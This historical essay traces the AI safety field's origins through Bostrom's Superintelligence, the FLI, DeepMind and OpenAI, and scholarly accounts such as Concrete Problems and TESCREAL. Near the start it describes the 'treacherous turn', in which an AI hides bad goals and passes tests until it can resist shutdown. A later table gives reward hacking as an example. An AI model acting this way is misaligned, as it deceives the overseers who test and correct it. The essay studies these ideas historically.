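*Superintelligence* gathered arguments that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had developed over more than a decade. Bostrom explained orthogonality and instrumental convergence, compared ways to control a superintelligence, and discussed coherent extrapolated volition at length as a possible goal for it.

He also gave a name, the "treacherous turn", to a difficulty with testing AI. A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to cooperate, because its makers would otherwise shut it down. Once it is strong enough to resist them, the reason disappears. Suppose its makers begin 50 per cent confident that an AI is safe. If a dangerous AI would pass every test as reliably as a safe one, a pass tells them nothing. If a dangerous AI would give itself away one time in five, their confidence after ten independent tests is:

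0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.90

This is a serious objection to Goertzel's plan of learning from harmless early systems. But it depends on how consistently an AI can hide its aims, and on whether it becomes able to do so before people notice them.

Bostrom had also surveyed four groups with the philosopher Vincent Müller, and the results gave a different impression from the 2009 panel. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Two of the groups came from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on general AI, so they had already shown an interest in the subject. Only 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors replied, so the survey doesn't show that the profession had changed its mind.

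Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The institute paid Katja Grace to run an online reading group on the book. The institute's ideas, many of which Bostrom had contributed, reached a far larger public through him than through its own publications.

Also in 2014, the physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and three others. From 2 to 5 January 2015 they held a private meeting in Puerto Rico, where people from the institute met academic AI researchers and company founders. Soares later called the meeting a turning point. The organisers then published an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Horvitz and Selman, who had led the sceptical panel of 2009.

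The signatories could support the letter without accepting the institute's argument. It doesn't mention human extinction or an intelligence explosion, and its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly anybody would oppose. An accompanying list of research priorities did cite the institute's papers, along with work on computer security, law and the labour market. The organisers had described the problem in a way that people could support for very different reasons, which the institute had rarely tried to do.

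Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute was nearly six times the Singularity Institute's income in 2013. Almost 300 teams applied for grants, and in July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded 37 projects about $7 million, including nearly $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The Singularity Institute's main grant was $250,000, less than 4 per cent of the total. Most of the rest went to university researchers, many of whom had never worked on the subject. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy.

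The institute contributed to this substantially but indirectly. It had convinced Tallinn, who helped fund two of the new organisations, and had supplied many of the ideas in the book that Musk recommended. Tegmark and Russell gave the subject a scientific standing that the institute lacked. Hassabis had also warned Musk about AI when they met in 2012.

### How DeepMind met its first investor

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence. Legg was the institute's link to the company. He had worked with Goertzel, and the institute's Canadian branch had awarded him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2011 he told an interviewer for LessWrong that, of the risks facing the world this century, AI worried him most.

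Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a history of DeepMind based on long interviews with Hassabis. *Book Review*, an essay on the Millicosm blog, summarises his account of the first investment in the company. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* dates Hassabis's talk in San Francisco to August 2010, which fits that year's Summit.

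Hassabis has told interviewers that he first spoke to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house, where he expected to have only a minute or so with him. He knew that Thiel had played chess seriously, so he talked about why the bishop and the knight are so well balanced, and Thiel invited him back to present the company. Yudkowsky could still have introduced them, but this account means that Hassabis did not get the money through the introduction alone.

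Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, may have mattered more than Thiel. Mallaby gives him the main credit in an interview that Shortform (2026) summarises. Nosek argued for the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end, and Thiel gave his partners the freedom to make such bets. The summary is an imperfect record, as it misspells Nosek's name, but on this account Yudkowsky's connection to the money ran through Nosek as well as Thiel.

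Tallinn's fund joined DeepMind's second and third rounds of investment and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, but he took no part in the first round. The title of a forum post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, gives the impression that the two men funded the company together from the start. Someone who was evidently Tallinn called this moderately misleading in a comment.

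### Did the warnings help to start a race?

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate general AI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted to stop Altman's work, and Altman may have enjoyed giving him the credit. Altman is a good source on his own reasons for starting the company, but a less reliable one on who did the most to accelerate AI.

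Documents from 2015 support what he said about OpenAI. In February that year Altman recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if so, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December.

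Hassabis had hoped to avoid such a contest. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history, he wanted the best researchers to work in a single team, like the Manhattan Project. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and heard its plans. They then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. Yudkowsky was angry too, and later complained that OpenAI's launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation".

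Donors who feared AI then funded some of the companies competing to build it. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board to influence its approach to safety. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large round of investment. The founders of both companies had warned about AI, but according to the LessWrong review, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product.

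Each company could argue that a careful developer should build superintelligence before a careless one did. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 1999 but later changed his mind. The institute had been less successful at spreading his reasons for not racing to build superintelligence than at spreading his fear of it.

The technology would probably have arrived anyway. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto produced AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded the industry to invest in neural networks. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither breakthrough came from the institute's circle. The LessWrong review reports that by late 2012 Thiel had decided against putting more money into DeepMind, partly because it was too expensive and partly because AI had become too mainstream for him. If AI already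 seemed mainstream to an investor who liked unpopular ideas, DeepMind could probably have found its first money elsewhere within a few years.

Hassabis also had his own reasons for building general AI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its view that a single project offered the best chance of safety. He would almost certainly have tried to found a company like DeepMind even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky. The institute's influence on Legg is harder to separate out, but he was working on general AI before he won its prize.

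The case for blaming the warnings is stronger with OpenAI, because its founders said they started it partly out of fear of AI in Google's hands. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, while the LessWrong reviewer is not convinced and thinks Musk and Altman set it off for reasons unrelated to competition with China. Somebody would probably have challenged Google eventually, since there was so much money to make. The warnings most likely affected when the race began and who took part more than whether it happened. That is still a large effect, because a few extra years might have given safety research time to catch up.

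The same companies also hired people to do that research. Legg started a safety team at DeepMind. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the best-known early paper on safety in machine learning, had several co-authors who worked at OpenAI and Google.

### Competing accounts of the field's origin

That paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came out in June 2016. Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané described five ways in which a machine-learning system might cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as their example:

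| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Cover its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Make mistakes because people can't check everything it does |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office that are dangerous in a factory |

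Anyone who trains such systems can experiment on these problems without a theory of superintelligence. Amodei and his co-authors cited Bostrom and the institute's work, but they said that people could discuss accidents usefully without extreme scenarios. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit the Amodei paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

Three of the six authors of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that people who trace the field to machine learning treat as its start, had encountered the institute's ideas years earlier. Christiano helped to write the institute's first workshop result in 2012, Steinhardt attended a workshop in 2013, and Amodei joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011. This doesn't show that they agreed with the institute, and Amodei was openly doubtful on that call. Still, the paper seems more like a translation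 of an existing concern into machine learning than a separate beginning. Reward hacking, for instance, is close to the problem that Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about using the example of pictures of smiling faces.

Many participants say that the arguments drew them in. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* states that modern alignment research grew from Yudkowsky's work, and reports that many of today's leading researchers credit his essays or his Harry Potter novel with their decision to join. Such testimony is good evidence of why those particular people joined, but it doesn't show how many others joined for different reasons, and people may remember a persuasive essay better than a job offer or a friend who already worked in the field. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the field. However,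 the article criticises the community that this money supports, so Transformer has no obvious reason to exaggerate Yudkowsky's importance.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold together a community of people from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. The study emphasises the community more than the arguments. Wang draws on it to argue that this community's culture now drives much research and policy on AI.

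Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on the subject since January 2024, and that researchers and funders often share offices, houses and friends. It also reports that when David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. The institute had recruited in much the same way in Santa Clara.

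This is strong evidence of how the field keeps going and chooses its members, but weaker evidence of where the ideas came from, because a community like this could have formed around a good argument or a bad one. It also fits the institute's first years less well, since the institute had no rich movement behind it then and effective altruism took up the subject only later.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the values behind the attempt to build general AI go back further, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say that the people building general AI use the language of safety to avoid accountability, and they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they see as closely related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism,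 cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the term while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of how general AI became such a dominant goal.

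The early record supports much of their history. Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed their ideas on the Extropians list, and the institute began by trying to build a superintelligence. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 message to the Extropians list that contained a racial slur and the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people.

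The history does not settle whether the argument about AI is sound. Omohundro's reasoning about a chess robot does not depend on his readers' views of human improvement, and Wiener reached a similar worry from studying control systems. The charge about accountability fits companies that sell powerful AI while warning about it better than it fits the institute today, which wants governments to stop them. But it fits the institute's 1999 plan rather well, under which a few engineers would have decided everybody's future in secret.

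Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give safety engineering a much larger place. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", added others by following citations, and kept 383. The papers most often dealt with noise and unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. Undesirable behaviour, which included work on corrigibility, was the rarest of their eight categories. They conclude that AI safety extends older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks.

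This result comes partly from the review's method. The word "robust" brings in many statistical papers whose authors may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review also leaves out, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where the institute and its followers published much of their work. The review does show that people outside the institute also worked on making AI reliable, but it can't show who persuaded people to worry about losing control of AI.

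Studies of who works with whom have a similar limit. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and ethics research to work on bias, justice and accountability. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. After five steps along co-author links, 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the labels at random.

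The safety and ethics groups are further apart than chance would make them, but some of the other figures are less striking than they look. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. With random labels the figure was still 86.4 per cent, because a few prolific authors connect most of the people in such networks. About half of the authors who had published at least two of the papers had used terms from both fields. The study includes an account of the field's origins as background, but its data could not test that account because the earliest papers date from twenty years after the institute opened.

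The dispute over credit is partly about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the term should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find that many researchers define it similarly but in practice reserve it for work on catastrophic risks from future machines. The broader definition includes the 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, which the institute did not influence. The institute is much harder to leave out under the narrower definition, because it reached Tallinn, Legg and Christiano before most universities or companies had anyone working on the problem.
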